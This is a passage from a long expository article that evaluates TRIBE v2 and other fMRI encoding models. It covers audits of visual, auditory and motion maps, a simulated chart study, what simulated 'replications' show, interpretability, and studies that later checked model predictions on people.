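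Eccentricity was less consistent. With the original ring, the fitted values did not match the atlas (r = −0.129, p = 0.724). But when Strawa redrew the ring to keep its area constant as it moved outward, the correlation rose to 0.469 (p = 0.014). It was 0.440 when he defined the frame as reaching 5 degrees from the center instead of 10, and 0.755 at 20 degrees. TRIBE v2 does not use visual angle, so these definitions affect the result only by changing how the program draws the ring.

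A real position map should persist under such changes. Strawa had expected the gradient to be a response to some global property of the image that happens to vary with the ring's position, and he interprets it that way. The constant-area ring shows that area can't be the whole explanation, but the ring's width, the size of the checks and the distance to the frame's edge remain candidates. He does not rule out a weak but real position signal. The correlations of 0.44 to 0.76 are also far higher than any from the stand-in without maps, so the global properties he built into that stand-in do not fully explain the effect.

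### A signal locked to the wedge

Another result fits poorly with a complete loss of position. A vertex with a receptive field should respond once per turn of the wedge, while one that responds to the wedge's orientation should respond twice, because the orientation is the same at twelve o'clock and six o'clock. Strawa found that the once-per-turn rhythm made up 0.744 of the two rhythms' combined power. His key for interpreting the audit lists a share below 0.5 as part of the pattern that confirms the absence of a position code, so the confirmation is incomplete. He still keeps the verdict and treats the rhythm as an open problem.

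The share is also higher than the 0.60 for the stand-in with a nearly perfect map, so it can't simply measure map quality. Strawa suggests it could reflect a general response that follows the wedge without any spatial organization, or coarse spatial information that his comparison with the atlas misses.

Both would be partly true if all the vertices responded most strongly to the same wedge position. V-JEPA 2's features for a patch may depend slightly on its position, so the average over patches could change a little as the wedge turns. The whole early visual cortex would then respond once per turn, at the same moment. The prediction would contain some information about the wedge's position but no map, which would fit the nearly uniform maps that Strawa obtained. Comparing the timing of the response across vertices would test this.

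### No map of pitch

TRIBE v2 responds to tones. Every vertex that Strawa examined in A1 and the surrounding auditory belt passed his threshold for a good fit, and the predicted response in A1 fell to about two standard deviations below average during silence. But nearly all the vertices responded most strongly to the same pitch, around 1.2 kHz. The middle half of their best frequencies spanned only 0.14 octaves, a difference of about 10%, compared with two octaves, a factor of four, in the stand-in with a map. Best frequencies also showed no gradient along A1 (r = −0.067, with p = 0.418 in the spin test and 0.343 after shuffling the bands).

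Tones with the same physical amplitude do not sound equally loud, so the shared preference might reflect loudness. Strawa repeated the test with tones adjusted to sound equally loud and again found no gradient. Resolution is a more serious limit, because A1 has only 22 vertices on the left and 23 on the right of the model's surface. That makes a weak gradient hard to detect, but it doesn't explain why vertices at opposite ends of A1 have nearly identical responses to all ten bands.

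A known step in the model's design explains the missing visual map, but none explains this failure. Strawa lists the sounds in the training data, the features from Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0, and the way the rest of the model combines those features as possible causes, but cannot tell which is responsible. Speech and film sound usually contain many frequencies at once, so brain recordings of people listening to them may reveal little about which pitch each point of A1 responds to most strongly.

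The features could also be the cause. They seem to come from the later half of the sound network's layers, where much of the frequency detail may already be lost.

The tests on speech give some support to this explanation. Moussa and Toneva adjusted RABBiT's speech network to brain recordings during training, which may partly explain why it beat TRIBE v2 in auditory areas. When they froze the network, as Meta did with its own, RABBiT's accuracy fell to about 60 percent of its former level, while switching to a larger speech network made hardly any difference. Features not adapted to brain recordings may therefore limit accuracy in auditory cortex, although these tests measured accuracy on stories and did not map responses to pure tones. Running the tone sweeps through RABBiT would be a useful comparison, especially as its surface has about four times as many points per area.

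The audit also shows why a good encoding score in A1 or V1 is not evidence of a map. If the points in a region mostly rise and fall together, a model can score well at every point by predicting only their common time course. Moussa and Toneva checked RABBiT for this by subtracting the region's average from every point, in both the predictions and the scans, and correlating what was left. Once adapted to each listener, RABBiT still outperformed personal linear models on this measure. The same calculation for TRIBE v2 would show how much of its accuracy in sensory areas reflects detail within a region, and would need no new scans.

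### Motion in the right place

The contrast between moving and still dots was strong in MT+ (d = 4.31, p = 0.001) and much weaker across the rest of the cortex (d = 0.67). MT+ covers 0.42 percent of the cortex but contained 22 percent of the roughly 205 vertices with the largest contrast (the top 1 percent), about 52 times the share expected by chance.

MT+ has about 86 vertices, and about 45 of them are among the top 205. A random selection of 205 would include about one. MT+ could account for at most 86 of the top 205, or 42 percent, so the model reached about half the possible maximum. The other 160 top vertices lie outside the atlas's borders for MT+, though Strawa describes the main cluster as focal and in the expected place on each hemisphere.

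The precision depended on whether the videos had a silent soundtrack, which should not matter. They had one by default, and when Strawa removed it, the share of top vertices inside MT+ fell from 22 to 10.7 percent and d fell to 3.25. Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 turns silence into features, whereas a missing soundtrack gives the model zeros. The response to motion is clear in both cases, but anyone who reports a simulated effect size should also report whether the videos had a silent soundtrack or none.

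Motion can still be detected after averaging because detecting it does not require knowing where it happens. Suppose an image has four patches and one feature measures how much each patch moves. Moving dots might give (3, 3, 3, 3) and still dots (0, 0, 0, 0), so the averages, 3 and 0, still differ. Averaging may preserve the direction of motion less well. If dots stream outward from the center, those on the left move left and those on the right move right, so features for direction could cancel in the average. Strawa did not test direction, and a study of how MT+ distinguishes kinds of motion would need to.

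Bladon and Bent's frozen-motion streaks for MT agree with his result, but they also show that still images can activate the model's MT. Their best streaked image produced a predicted response of 0.49, the highest of their seven regions, while random noise averaged −0.21. A simulated response in MT therefore does not prove that anything in the stimulus moved. A contrast like the one in the audit is safer because both conditions use the same kind of dots.

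### Bubble charts and surface charts

In September 2026, Erfan Nasirzadeh Orang and Zack While of Youngstown State University tested the model on charts, which look nothing like its training films. In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, they simulated two experiments that Walden and colleagues published in 2018, in which twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about charts while lying in a scanner. Bubble charts show each observation as a separate circle, whose position, size and color give its values. Surface charts show the same data as a three-dimensional landscape. Drawing on evolutionary theory, Walden's team thought that a landscape might engage brain processes that separate symbols do not. They found stronger responses to surface charts in regions along the underside of the brain.

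The first experiment used color charts with four variables. A surface chart can show only three, so participants saw two surface charts side by side. The second experiment used gray charts with three variables, so one surface chart was enough. Each experiment had 60 matched pairs of charts.

Nasirzadeh Orang and While obtained the original images and turned each into a three-second silent clip. The procedure comes from *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026), in which Meta researchers used the model to generate artificial scans for training image decoders. That paper calls such clips "significantly out-of-distribution" because every training video contained natural motion. For each chart, Nasirzadeh Orang and While used the first predicted second, which corresponds to five seconds after the picture appeared. The next two seconds gave similar results. They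 then subtracted the response to each bubble chart from the response to its matching surface chart and averaged the differences over the 60 pairs.

The original z-scores reflect variation among 20 people, but the model gives one fixed response and so has no equivalent scores. Nasirzadeh Orang and While therefore checked only whether the same type of chart produced the stronger predicted response in each cortical region where Walden's team had reported a difference.

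| Region | Stronger in people | Predicted surface minus bubble | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Color charts** | | | |
| Left superior lateral occipital | Surface | +0.056 | Yes |
| Right fusiform | Surface | +0.041 | Yes |
| Left fusiform | Surface | +0.019 | Yes |
| Left inferior lateral occipital | Surface | −0.030 | No |
| Left superior parietal | Bubble | +0.038 | No |
| Left middle frontal | Bubble | −0.011 | Yes |
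| Right anterior cingulate | Bubble | −0.017 | Yes |
| Right precentral | Bubble | −0.021 | Yes |
| Left occipital pole | Bubble | −0.087 | Yes |
| **Gray charts** | | | |
| Left superior lateral occipital | Surface | +0.142 | Yes |
| Right fusiform | Surface | +0.095 | Yes |
| Left middle frontal | Surface | +0.012 | Yes |
| Right superior frontal | Surface | −0.011 | No |
| Right cuneus | Bubble | −0.049 | Yes |

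### What 11 matches out of 14 are worth

If a fair coin decided each predicted direction, the chance of at least 11 matches would be

(364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 470 / 16,384 ≈ 2.9%

The four numbers in the numerator count the ways to get 11, 12, 13 and 14 matches. The result is weaker evidence than it looks because the clusters are not independent coin flips. The same 60 pairs of charts produce all the results within an experiment, and nearby regions tend to respond together in the model. The left and right fusiform clusters will usually both match or both miss. Some regions also appear in both experiments, with similar charts.

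Suppose the 14 clusters formed seven pairs whose members always matched or missed together. At least 10 matches would then occur by chance 23 percent of the time (29 in 128), and at least 12 would occur 6 percent of the time (8 in 128). The observed 11 matches fall between these two cases, so the result could easily be unremarkable.

A very crude rule does just as well, getting 12 of the 14 right. It predicts a stronger response to surface charts in the lateral occipital and fusiform regions, which respond to objects, and a stronger response to bubble charts everywhere else. The rule was made up after seeing the answers, so it would probably do worse on new data, but it shows that one broad distinction between the two chart types could account for most of the matches.

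Nasirzadeh Orang and While report that the agreement was concentrated in visual regions. The difference in counts is small, since seven of the eight occipital and fusiform clusters matched and so did four of the six others. The effect sizes are more informative. The frontal, cingulate and precentral differences were all between 0.011 and 0.021 in magnitude, which is very small for a model whose output for an ordinary video spans about 0.9. The confidence intervals for these differences exclude zero, but they describe only how much the prediction varies from chart to chart, not whether a difference of 0.011 would be detectable in people.

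The comparison also can't detect false positives, because it covers only regions where people showed a difference. A model that predicted large differences all over the cortex would not score worse for the ones that people don't have. Matching regions by name adds some error, because the original clusters and the atlas on the model's surface have different borders.

### The missing question and the parietal mismatch

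Participants in the original experiments had a question to answer, while TRIBE v2 received only the chart. Some questions required reading a value from the chart, and others required combining several pieces of information. Answering takes working memory, comparison and a choice of response, which could all differ between the two chart types and contribute to the frontal results. Nasirzadeh Orang and While think the lack of a task may partly explain the weaker agreement in frontal areas.

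Adding the question to the model's input would not solve the problem. TRIBE v2 does not read text from images, so the question would have to be supplied as speech or a transcript, which simulates hearing it rather than reading it. Both charts in a pair also had the same question, so much of its effect would cancel in the subtraction. In people the effect doesn't cancel, because answering the same question takes different mental steps with a landscape than with a set of circles.

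The left superior parietal region is harder to explain. People responded more to bubble charts there, but the model predicted a stronger response to surface charts, by 0.038 for the color charts. The difference for the gray charts was in the same direction and larger, at 0.146, although Walden's team reported no parietal cluster in that experiment. The mismatch remained when Nasirzadeh Orang and While removed the average response of the whole cortex from each pair. Because this region is associated with processing visual space, they find the missing question a less natural explanation and suspect that the model may handle charts differently from people.

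The task could still contribute, because people who look up values on a bubble chart must move their eyes and attention from circle to circle. Spatial averaging is another possible explanation, because bubble charts differ from surface charts largely in how their parts are arranged, and the model receives little of that information. Scanning people while they look at the same charts with no question to answer would help separate the explanations. If their parietal response were still stronger for bubble charts, the error would be in the model.

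### Which experiments suit the model

The evidence is strongest for contrasts in what a stimulus contains, such as faces against houses or moving dots against still ones. Another encoding model, RABBiT, gives similar results for speech. Moussa and Toneva used it to simulate a comparison that Meta's team left out, natural against distorted speech, with 32 recordings in both versions. RABBiT predicted a stronger response to natural speech in several left-hemisphere language areas, including the angular gyrus and the anterior temporal lobe. This is a weaker test than Meta's because they compared the predicted pattern with published findings, not with scans of people who heard the same recordings.

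The model is unsuitable for experiments on visual position, including some that don't look like mapping studies. Simulations of where to put a face in an advertisement, or how far apart to place two pictures, mainly vary position, which the averaging removes. Strawa also advises against using the model for frequency-selective experiments. His results with tones don't show that it would miss the difference between a high voice and a low one, since voices differ in more than pitch, but that contrast would need its own comparison with real scans.

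For charts and other designed images, Nasirzadeh Orang and While recommend the model only as a supplementary tool for comparing visual effects. It is a poor choice for studying how hard a chart is to use, because that depends on the viewer's task. A stronger predicted response also does not necessarily mean a more engaging stimulus, since *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* found no link between the two.

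Even a suitable contrast can pick up effects of how the researcher prepared the stimuli. Redrawing a ring created an apparent eccentricity map, and a silent soundtrack doubled the precision of the motion result. Simulations are easy to repeat, so a researcher can vary the frame size, background and soundtrack before trusting a result. Mirroring the pictures is another check. In people, swapping left and right would shift activity in early visual cortex from one hemisphere to the other. If the predicted map hardly changes, the model is missing that part of the response.

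## What a match between simulation and scan does and does not show

D'Ascoli and colleagues write that they "replicate" classic experiments in simulation. Replicating a study usually means repeating it with new data, and a successful replication gives more reason to believe the original finding. Meta's team scanned nobody for its simulations, so a match between simulation and scan is not a replication in this sense.

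### Replicating a finding and testing a model

A patch of the fusiform gyrus responds more to faces than to other things. A second laboratory could test this finding by showing the same pictures to new volunteers, which *Open and reproducible science practices in psychoneuroendocrinology* calls a direct replication. A conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with a different method and sample, for example by using electrodes instead of a scanner. Someone who builds a model can also check whether it reproduces this known result. Or they can write down what the model predicts for an experiment that nobody has run, and then scan people.

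| Kind of study | New data from people | A mismatch mainly casts doubt on |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a study on new people | Yes | The original finding |
| Conceptual replication | Yes | The original finding, or how far it generalizes |
| Testing a model against known results | No | The model |
| Predicting an unknown result | Yes, afterward | The model |

Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, propose a stricter definition, under which a study is a replication only if success would raise confidence in the earlier claim and failure would lower it. They think many so-called conceptual replications don't qualify, because when one fails, researchers conclude at most that the effect has limits.

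Meta's simulations aren't replications either. If the model had predicted no response to faces in the fusiform gyrus, people would have doubted the model rather than the face area. In Strawa's audit, TRIBE v2 did fail to predict a known result, the map of visual position, and he reported this as a limitation of the model. The simulated localizers test a model against known results. So does the study of bubble and surface charts, even though Nasirzadeh Orang and While call it a conceptual replication. They write that they were evaluating the model, and that its agreement with the earlier scans does not independently confirm those scans.

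A match does provide a little information about people, because TRIBE v2 learned from 25 people who were not in the IBC experiments. If a contrast measured with isolated pictures also appears in a model trained on films, the effect probably isn't limited to isolated pictures. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* (Jain, Vo and colleagues, 2024) lists this check first among the uses of simulated experiments.

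### From the face area to experiments in general

The case for trusting the simulations runs roughly like this:

1. Given the pictures from a face localizer, TRIBE v2 predicts a response in the region where people show one.
2. The best explanation is that the model has learned how the brain responds to different kinds of stimuli.
3. The experiments that Meta simulated are typical of those that researchers would want to simulate.
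4. So researchers can trust the model's predictions for other experiments.

D'Ascoli and colleagues conclude only that the model "holds promise" for such experiments, which is weaker than the argument's last line. Meta comes closer to that line in its announcement, where it describes testing theories without human subjects. The face area appeared in the predicted maps, so the argument depends on whether something else could explain that success and how typical the experiments were.

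The simulated face area might come from the training data. The 25 people whose scans trained the model have face areas, and 17 of those 25 people watched videos. The four who supplied most of the hours watched six seasons of *Friends*, which rarely goes long without a face on screen. The model learned to reproduce their responses, so it is not surprising that its output includes a face area.

One objection is that the match is circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* explains circular analysis, or "double dipping", in the narrow sense of using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. Meta's team avoided this by keeping the IBC scans out of training. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) defines it more broadly as testing a model in a way that it almost always passes, then accepting it because it passed. Under that definition,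 the strength of the objection depends on how likely TRIBE v2 would have been to find the face area even if it were a poor guide to other experiments.

Suppose a model that is good for experiments in general would pass the face test 95 percent of the time, and a model that has learned only the strongest regularities in film scans would pass 80 percent. If the two were considered equally likely beforehand, a pass would raise the probability of the good model from 50 percent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 percent. Passing a harder test instead, which the two would pass 70 and 10 percent of the time, would raise it to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.10) ≈ 88 percent.

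Rubinov proposes comparing a new model with a benchmark that contains existing knowledge. For the face localizer, a researcher could mark every second of *Friends* in which a face is visible, compute a face contrast directly from the training scans, and correlate it with the IBC map. If this contrast matched the IBC map as well as TRIBE v2's does, the simulation would have added little to what the scans already contained.

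Defenders of the model can fairly point out that it received no information about where the face area is or when a face was on screen, and that photographs shown for one second are very different from films. Faces in films also appear with bodies, voices and rooms. A model that had learned only to detect people would have predicted similar maps for faces and bodies, but TRIBE v2 placed the two in different regions.

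The reply rules out plain memorization and shows that the model can transfer distinctions between categories from films to photographs. It does not show whether the model can do the same for other distinctions. The change from films to photographs makes the success more impressive, but if the place area had failed to appear, the team could have blamed the unfamiliar pictures.

Meta's team also knew what the maps should look like, and the analysis involved choices, such as how to compute the contrast and which atlas parcel stands for which region. Researchers who know the right answer may keep adjusting such choices until they get it, often without realizing it. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but the paper mentions no analysis plan written in advance. Strawa at least wrote down his hypotheses before he ran the model.

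Selection is harder to judge. Meta reported about ten of IBC's 530 contrasts. Many of the others involve tasks TRIBE v2 can't simulate, so the small number is not in itself suspicious. But the paper doesn't give the number of contrasts the team tried. If a model works for half of all contrasts, a team that tries twenty will have about ten successes to report, and a reader who sees only those will think the model always works.

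The weakest premise is that these experiments are typical. Faces, places and speech produce some of the largest effects in fMRI, and training favors large effects because it minimizes squared error. Suppose a feature is present half the time and raises a vertex's response by *a* standard deviations. Learning that effect lowers the mean squared error by *a*²/4 of the vertex's variance, which is about 6 percent for *a* = 0.5 and 0.06 percent for *a* = 0.05. An effect a tenth as large reduces the error by only a hundredth as much, and noise can easily hide it. Simulation would be most useful for small effects, which take the most scanning to detect. It can miss even large effects, as Strawa found with visual position.

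### When the model and the literature disagree

If TRIBE v2 predicted a stronger response to faces than to houses in the parahippocampal place area, nearly everyone would conclude that the model is wrong, because many laboratories have found the opposite. The simulation could still be useful if someone worked out why the model made that prediction.

Jain and colleagues describe a mismatch between a simulation and a scanning study by Chien and Honey, in which people heard a story with its paragraphs in the wrong order. In the scans, the influence of the wrong preceding paragraph faded at about the same rate in all brain regions. An encoding model built on a language model predicted that it would fade faster in the auditory cortex than in the precuneus. Researchers examined the language model and found that each of its units lost old context at its own fixed rate. The model also retained irrelevant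 text even when ignoring it would have helped to predict the next word. The mismatch therefore probably came from the language model, and it suggests using a network that can drop old context when the topic changes.

A laboratory might scan 20 people and publish a false finding that a frontal region responds more to pictures of kitchens than to pictures of bathrooms. What a simulation could reveal depends on what went wrong.

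If the result was a fluke of noise in those 20 scans, the model would match it only by chance, because it was not trained on them. A mismatch would then be some evidence that the finding is false, but its strength depends on how often the model gets real effects right. Suppose half of such findings are true and the model matches the direction of a false one half the time, by luck. (Of 190 claims in six replication efforts in the social and behavioral sciences, 90 replicated, according to Nosek and Errington.) If the model gets the direction of real effects right 90 percent of the time, a mismatch lowers the probability that the kitchen finding is true from 50 percent to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 17 percent. If it gets them right only 60 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 44 percent. Nobody has measured this rate for TRIBE v2 across a broad set of experiments.

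A mismatch can be hard to interpret. A simulation of an experiment on concrete and abstract words, which Jain and colleagues review, agreed with the published result in some regions and not in others. The original experiment might be partly unreliable, or the difference might come from the methods or from chance variation in brain activity. The developers of the simulation tool treat their result as one more piece of evidence.

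In the kitchen example, the difference in people could also be real but misinterpreted. Perhaps the kitchen photographs were more cluttered, and the region responds to clutter. TRIBE v2 would receive the same photographs and might reproduce the difference for the same reason, making the wrong interpretation look better supported. It might also reproduce artifacts that recur in many fMRI studies, since its training scans contain them too.

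Simulation also has an advantage here, because a researcher can easily try thousands of other photographs. If the kitchen effect disappeared in simulation over thousands of photographs matched for clutter, the laboratory would have a good reason to repeat the scans with better pictures. Simulation has already been used to expand a study of how the brain combines two words. The original used 25 nouns and six color adjectives, while the simulated version, according to Jain and colleagues, used more than 147,000 phrases and identified the same two regions and several more.

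Failed replications are ambiguous even when no model is involved. Nosek and Errington recall Otto Loewi's demonstration that a frog's vagus nerve releases a chemical that slows the heart. He and others had trouble repeating it, and researchers realized much later that it worked well in winter frogs but poorly in summer frogs. Nosek and Errington regard replication with a new method as a milestone, because it requires a good understanding of both the theory and the method. A simulation could count as such a replication if researchers knew its error rate and agreed in advance to lower their confidence in any finding it failed to reproduce.

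### Prediction and explanation

A model could correctly predict the result of every experiment without explaining any of them. In IBM Think's *The brain in the machine*, Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, says that large generative models by construction "cannot advance our understanding of the brain", because understanding means explaining. Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania makes a narrower objection, that confusing a system's ability to predict with an ability to understand is a central misconception.

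Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, give examples of good predictions from bad theories. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicted the planets' motions accurately, although the planets don't move that way. Researchers trained neural networks on simulated orbits that followed Newton's laws. The networks predicted the orbits well but failed on related physics problems, which suggests that they had not learned the laws. Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, sometimes predicted well without any information about the task, by using patterns in the sequence of choices.

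TRIBE v2 is of little help in settling the dispute over whether the face area serves faces or expertise. The model predicts a strong response to faces, which both sides expect. It can't simulate a person who spends weeks learning to recognize Greebles, because its predictions don't depend on what the viewer has learned.

Jean-Rémi King, one of the model's developers, told IBM Think that controlled experiments give precise results that often don't connect, and that training one model across many conditions is an attempt to connect them. Stanislaw Wozniak of IBM Research considers large models very helpful for finding patterns in vast amounts of neuroscientific data, but warns that they cope much worse than brains with unfamiliar situations. In the paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues concede that a neural network can be a "black box" that hides the reasons for its predictions, but they argue that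 TRIBE v2 can break the cortex's functional organization into interpretable parts.

King and Wozniak defend the models as useful tools, which is compatible with Kording's objection. Friston's claim goes further, probably too far. Serre and Pavlick, who share much of his worry, argue that working out what a model computes can suggest hypotheses about the brain even if the brain computes differently. The forgetting simulation is a modest example. Its failure suggests that the brain has some way to discard old context that the network lacked, a hypothesis researchers can test.

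### Looking inside TRIBE v2

How much TRIBE v2 can help explain brain responses depends on what researchers find when they examine the model. The weights of its output layer form a set of maps over the cortex, and the model combines these maps to make each prediction.

D'Ascoli and colleagues extracted five patterns with independent component analysis, a method that describes such maps as mixtures of a few underlying patterns that are as statistically independent as possible. They compared these patterns with five maps from NeuroSynth, a tool that pools published brain-imaging results by keyword: "primary auditory", "language", "motion", "default network" and "visual". Each pattern correlated strongly with one of the NeuroSynth maps.

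The team chose the number of patterns and the keywords, and the paper doesn't explain either choice. It also calls the patterns the "top five", although it notes that the method does not rank them. Asking for ten patterns might have split the familiar networks or produced patterns that match no keyword.

A bigger problem is that the patterns may describe the scans better than they describe the model. Points that rise and fall together in the training scans will tend to get similar weights in any model that predicts those scans well. Neuroscientists already find such networks by running the same kind of analysis directly on scans, and running it on the training scans would show whether the model adds anything. In the newspaper column *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*, Naveen A makes the related point that recovering the large-scale map of the brain's functions is not the same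 as recovering their mechanism. The patterns are still a useful guide to the model. The one for motion was part of why Strawa expected a response in MT+, which he found.

D'Ascoli and colleagues also retrained the model with one or two of its three inputs removed, using the recordings of the four Algonauts participants. Retraining lets the model compensate with the inputs it still has, so a drop in the score shows what the missing input contributed that the others could not. Switching off an input in the finished model would instead show how much that model relies on it. The researchers then colored each point of the brain by how well text, sound and video each predicted it alone. Points that both sound and video predicted well appeared in a mixed color, and the researchers interpret this mixing as a measure of multisensory integration.

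This interpretation is doubtful because the inputs are correlated in films. Suppose a region responds only to the sight of faces. In the film, people talk half the time, and a face is visible during 80 percent of the talking and 20 percent of the rest. Speech and faces then correlate at 0.6. A model that received only the soundtrack could predict the region's response with a correlation of up to 0.6, and the region would appear in a mixed color even though it doesn't combine sight and sound.

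In the team's own map, sound and text together predicted the signal in parts of the ventricles, which have no neurons and so cannot integrate the two. A more direct test of integration would compare responses to clips with their original soundtrack and with another scene's soundtrack, first in the model and then in a scanner. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends this order for mechanisms found in models generally, which should lead to testable hypotheses and not replace evidence from the field concerned.

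### Why a good prediction score can mislead

Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* that a high score doesn't guarantee that a model resembles the brain, which makes it more important to examine the model itself. They used scans of eight people who saw the same 515 photographs several times. The repeats let them identify patterns of response across the visual cortex that recur reliably in a person. They then checked which of these patterns appeared in the predictions from image-recognition networks, and compared trained networks with copies whose weights were random.

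In 29 cases, the trained and random versions of a network predicted the brain about equally well, with an average difference in correlation of 0.0024. In 23 of those cases, one version, usually the trained one, recovered the reliable patterns better, and the gap was larger than in 90 percent of comparably matched pairs of human brains. An untrained network can therefore predict the response about as accurately as a trained one while missing more of the response's structure. The study covered only early and intermediate visual areas, so it doesn't show how often this happens in regions such as the face area. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) similarly concludes that the accuracy of models of the mouse visual cortex does not fully describe what they represent internally.

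Nobody has published this analysis for TRIBE v2. The BoldMoments dataset would allow it, because its ten participants saw each test clip ten times.

Comparisons with weak baselines can also mislead. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) examined 414 comparisons between language models and recordings from electrodes or magnetic sensors. The language model beat a simple baseline in 196 of them, but in none did it also beat stricter controls, such as random features of the same size or the model's own features shifted in time. However, the models predicted poorly overall, with a positive correlation with the recordings in only 35 of the 414 comparisons, so we can infer little from this result about a model with clearly positive scores.

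The controls are still worth using. D'Ascoli and colleagues tested whether TRIBE v2 predicts each point in the brain better than chance by comparing its correlations with those between unrelated random signals. This test rules out chance, but something as simple as whether anyone is speaking could still account for much of the score. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) recommends separately reporting accuracy on new data, the gain over simple baselines, the advantage over matched controls, and evidence for a specific computation.

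A useful control for the localizers would be to retrain TRIBE v2 with random weights in V-JEPA 2, its video network, and repeat the face experiment. If the face area still appeared, simple visual differences between the pictures could be enough to produce it. If it disappeared, the original result would depend on something V-JEPA 2 had learned from video.

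## Simulated predictions that were later checked on people

Correctly predicting the result of a new scanning experiment is stronger evidence for a model than matching a known result, because researchers can't steer the analysis toward an answer they don't have yet. How much stronger depends on what was new to the model. New stimuli test whether it has learned more than the responses to its training material, and new people test whether it has learned more than the peculiarities of a few brains. Researchers have run several such tests with other encoding models since 2023, but apparently none yet with TRIBE v2.

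### Predictions that nobody scanned

Researchers call the fusiform face area face-selective because faces activated it more than anything else they tried, but they have tried only a tiny fraction of all possible images. A single kind of non-face image that activated it more would refute the claim. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (2021), Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues used encoding models to look for one.

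The researchers scanned four people for about ten hours each, showing them the same 185 photographs at least 20 times. They then used features from an image-recognition network to fit models of the brain's face, place and body areas. When they trained the models on three people and tested them on the fourth person's responses to photographs the models had not seen, the predicted and measured responses correlated at 0.82 on average.

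The team also asked professors who had published extensively on these regions to predict the responses. The professors' predictions correlated with the scans at 0.77, not far behind the models. Much of that score comes from knowing that the face area responds most strongly to faces. Within a single category, where this knowledge doesn't help, the correlation was 0.39 for the models and 0.23 for the professors.

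The team then ran about 3.5 million images through the models and inspected the 5,000 with the highest predicted response in each region, all of which belonged to the expected category. They had planned to scan people as they viewed any exceptions, but found none, so they did not scan anyone viewing the top-ranked images. To check that the method could find exceptions, they applied it to supposedly face-selective units in an artificial network, and 85 percent of the top-ranked images were not faces.

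However, the search can find an exception only if the model predicts a strong response to it. If a non-face image strongly activates the real face area but the model predicts a weak response, the image ranks low and nobody examines it. Ratan Murty and colleagues doubt that their models would be accurate for line drawings, symbols or abstract pictures. Scanning people while they viewed the highest-ranked non-face images would have tested the prediction directly.

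*Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* also compared its language simulations only with published results. One simulation gave an encoding model 100 scrambled versions of a story to estimate how much preceding text each brain region uses. The model reproduced the known progression from short stretches of text in the auditory cortex to long ones in the parietal lobe, but its results suggested that some frontal regions use shorter stretches than the original study had reported. Jain and colleagues cite a later replication in people that found a similar result, but they don't present it as a planned test of the simulation. They recommend following simulations with experiments on people.

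MindSimulator (2025) generates artificial brain scans for particular people. According to *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, the model's developers trained it on the Natural Scenes Dataset, used the artificial scans to find regions selective for particular concepts, and compared these with regions identified by functional localizers. This comparison checks the locations against measurements but does not test predictions for new people.

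### Activating a region in new people

Closing the loop means using a model to choose stimuli and then measuring whether they have the predicted effect. Researchers first did this in monkeys, using images designed with the help of an artificial neural network to control the firing of neurons in visual area V4. Gu, Jamison and colleagues extended the approach to whole regions of the human brain in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (2023).

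Researchers averaged the predictions of eight encoding models, one for each participant in the Natural Scenes Dataset. For each of three brain regions, one selective for faces, one for bodies and one for words, they picked the 40 photographs with the highest predicted response and 40 with an average predicted response. They also used an image generator to make 40 synthetic images with high predicted responses and 40 with average ones. Six new people then viewed the images in a scanner. In all three regions, the images with high predictions produced stronger responses than those with average predictions, for both photographs and synthetic images.

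The predictions carried over to new people, but the comparison was easy. If nearly all the top images for the face area showed faces, as they did in Ratan Murty and colleagues' search, hand-picked pictures of faces would probably have worked too.

In a second, harder experiment, Gu and colleagues adjusted the models to each of the six people, generated images for each person's face area, and scanned the same people again. A person's face area responded somewhat more strongly to their own synthetic images than to images made for the others, but the difference was not significant. The six people's responses to the same images did differ, with correlations of only 0 to 0.35 between people, though part of that disagreement was noise.

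Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, made a less obvious prediction. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a scanner, and the team trained an encoding model on features from GPT2-XL, an older language model, to predict the average response of each person's left-hemisphere language network. On sentences left out of training, the predicted and measured responses had a correlation of 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56. The model therefore captured about 46 percent of the variance that any model could explain, or (0.38/0.56)².

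The team then searched about 1.8 million sentences and picked 250 with very high predicted responses, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and 250 with very low ones, such as "We were sitting on the couch". Three new people read these sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. The response to the first group was 86 percent higher than the response to the original sentences, and the response to the second was 98 percent lower.

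Four more people read many of the same sentences, grouped into blocks by kind. The kinds ranked in the same order, but the effects were smaller, at 13 percent higher and 57 percent lower. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

This is the clearest success of the group because both the people and the selected sentences were new. Few researchers would have guessed most of these sentences in advance. Tuckute and colleagues found that the brain's response depends largely on how surprising and well-formed a sentence is. A stricter test could include sentences chosen by a simple measure of surprise, to measure how much the encoding model adds beyond that.

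The experiment also shows that selecting extreme cases raises the correlation between predicted and measured responses. For the new people, the correlation was 0.43 across all 1,500 sentences, but 0.30 across the 1,000 ordinary ones. A model can distinguish the sentences that produce the strongest responses from those that produce the weakest, even if it ranks the ones in between poorly.

In a further experiment with two people, the team changed random sentences step by step to raise or lower the predicted response, instead of searching for existing sentences. The altered sentences raised the measured response by 57 percent, but the attempt to lower it failed. Tuckute and colleagues think it failed because many of the resulting sentences resembled word lists, which the model had not been trained on. Bladon and Bent's optimized images for TRIBE v2 could also be too unlike that model's training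 data for its predictions to hold.

### Separating regions that respond alike

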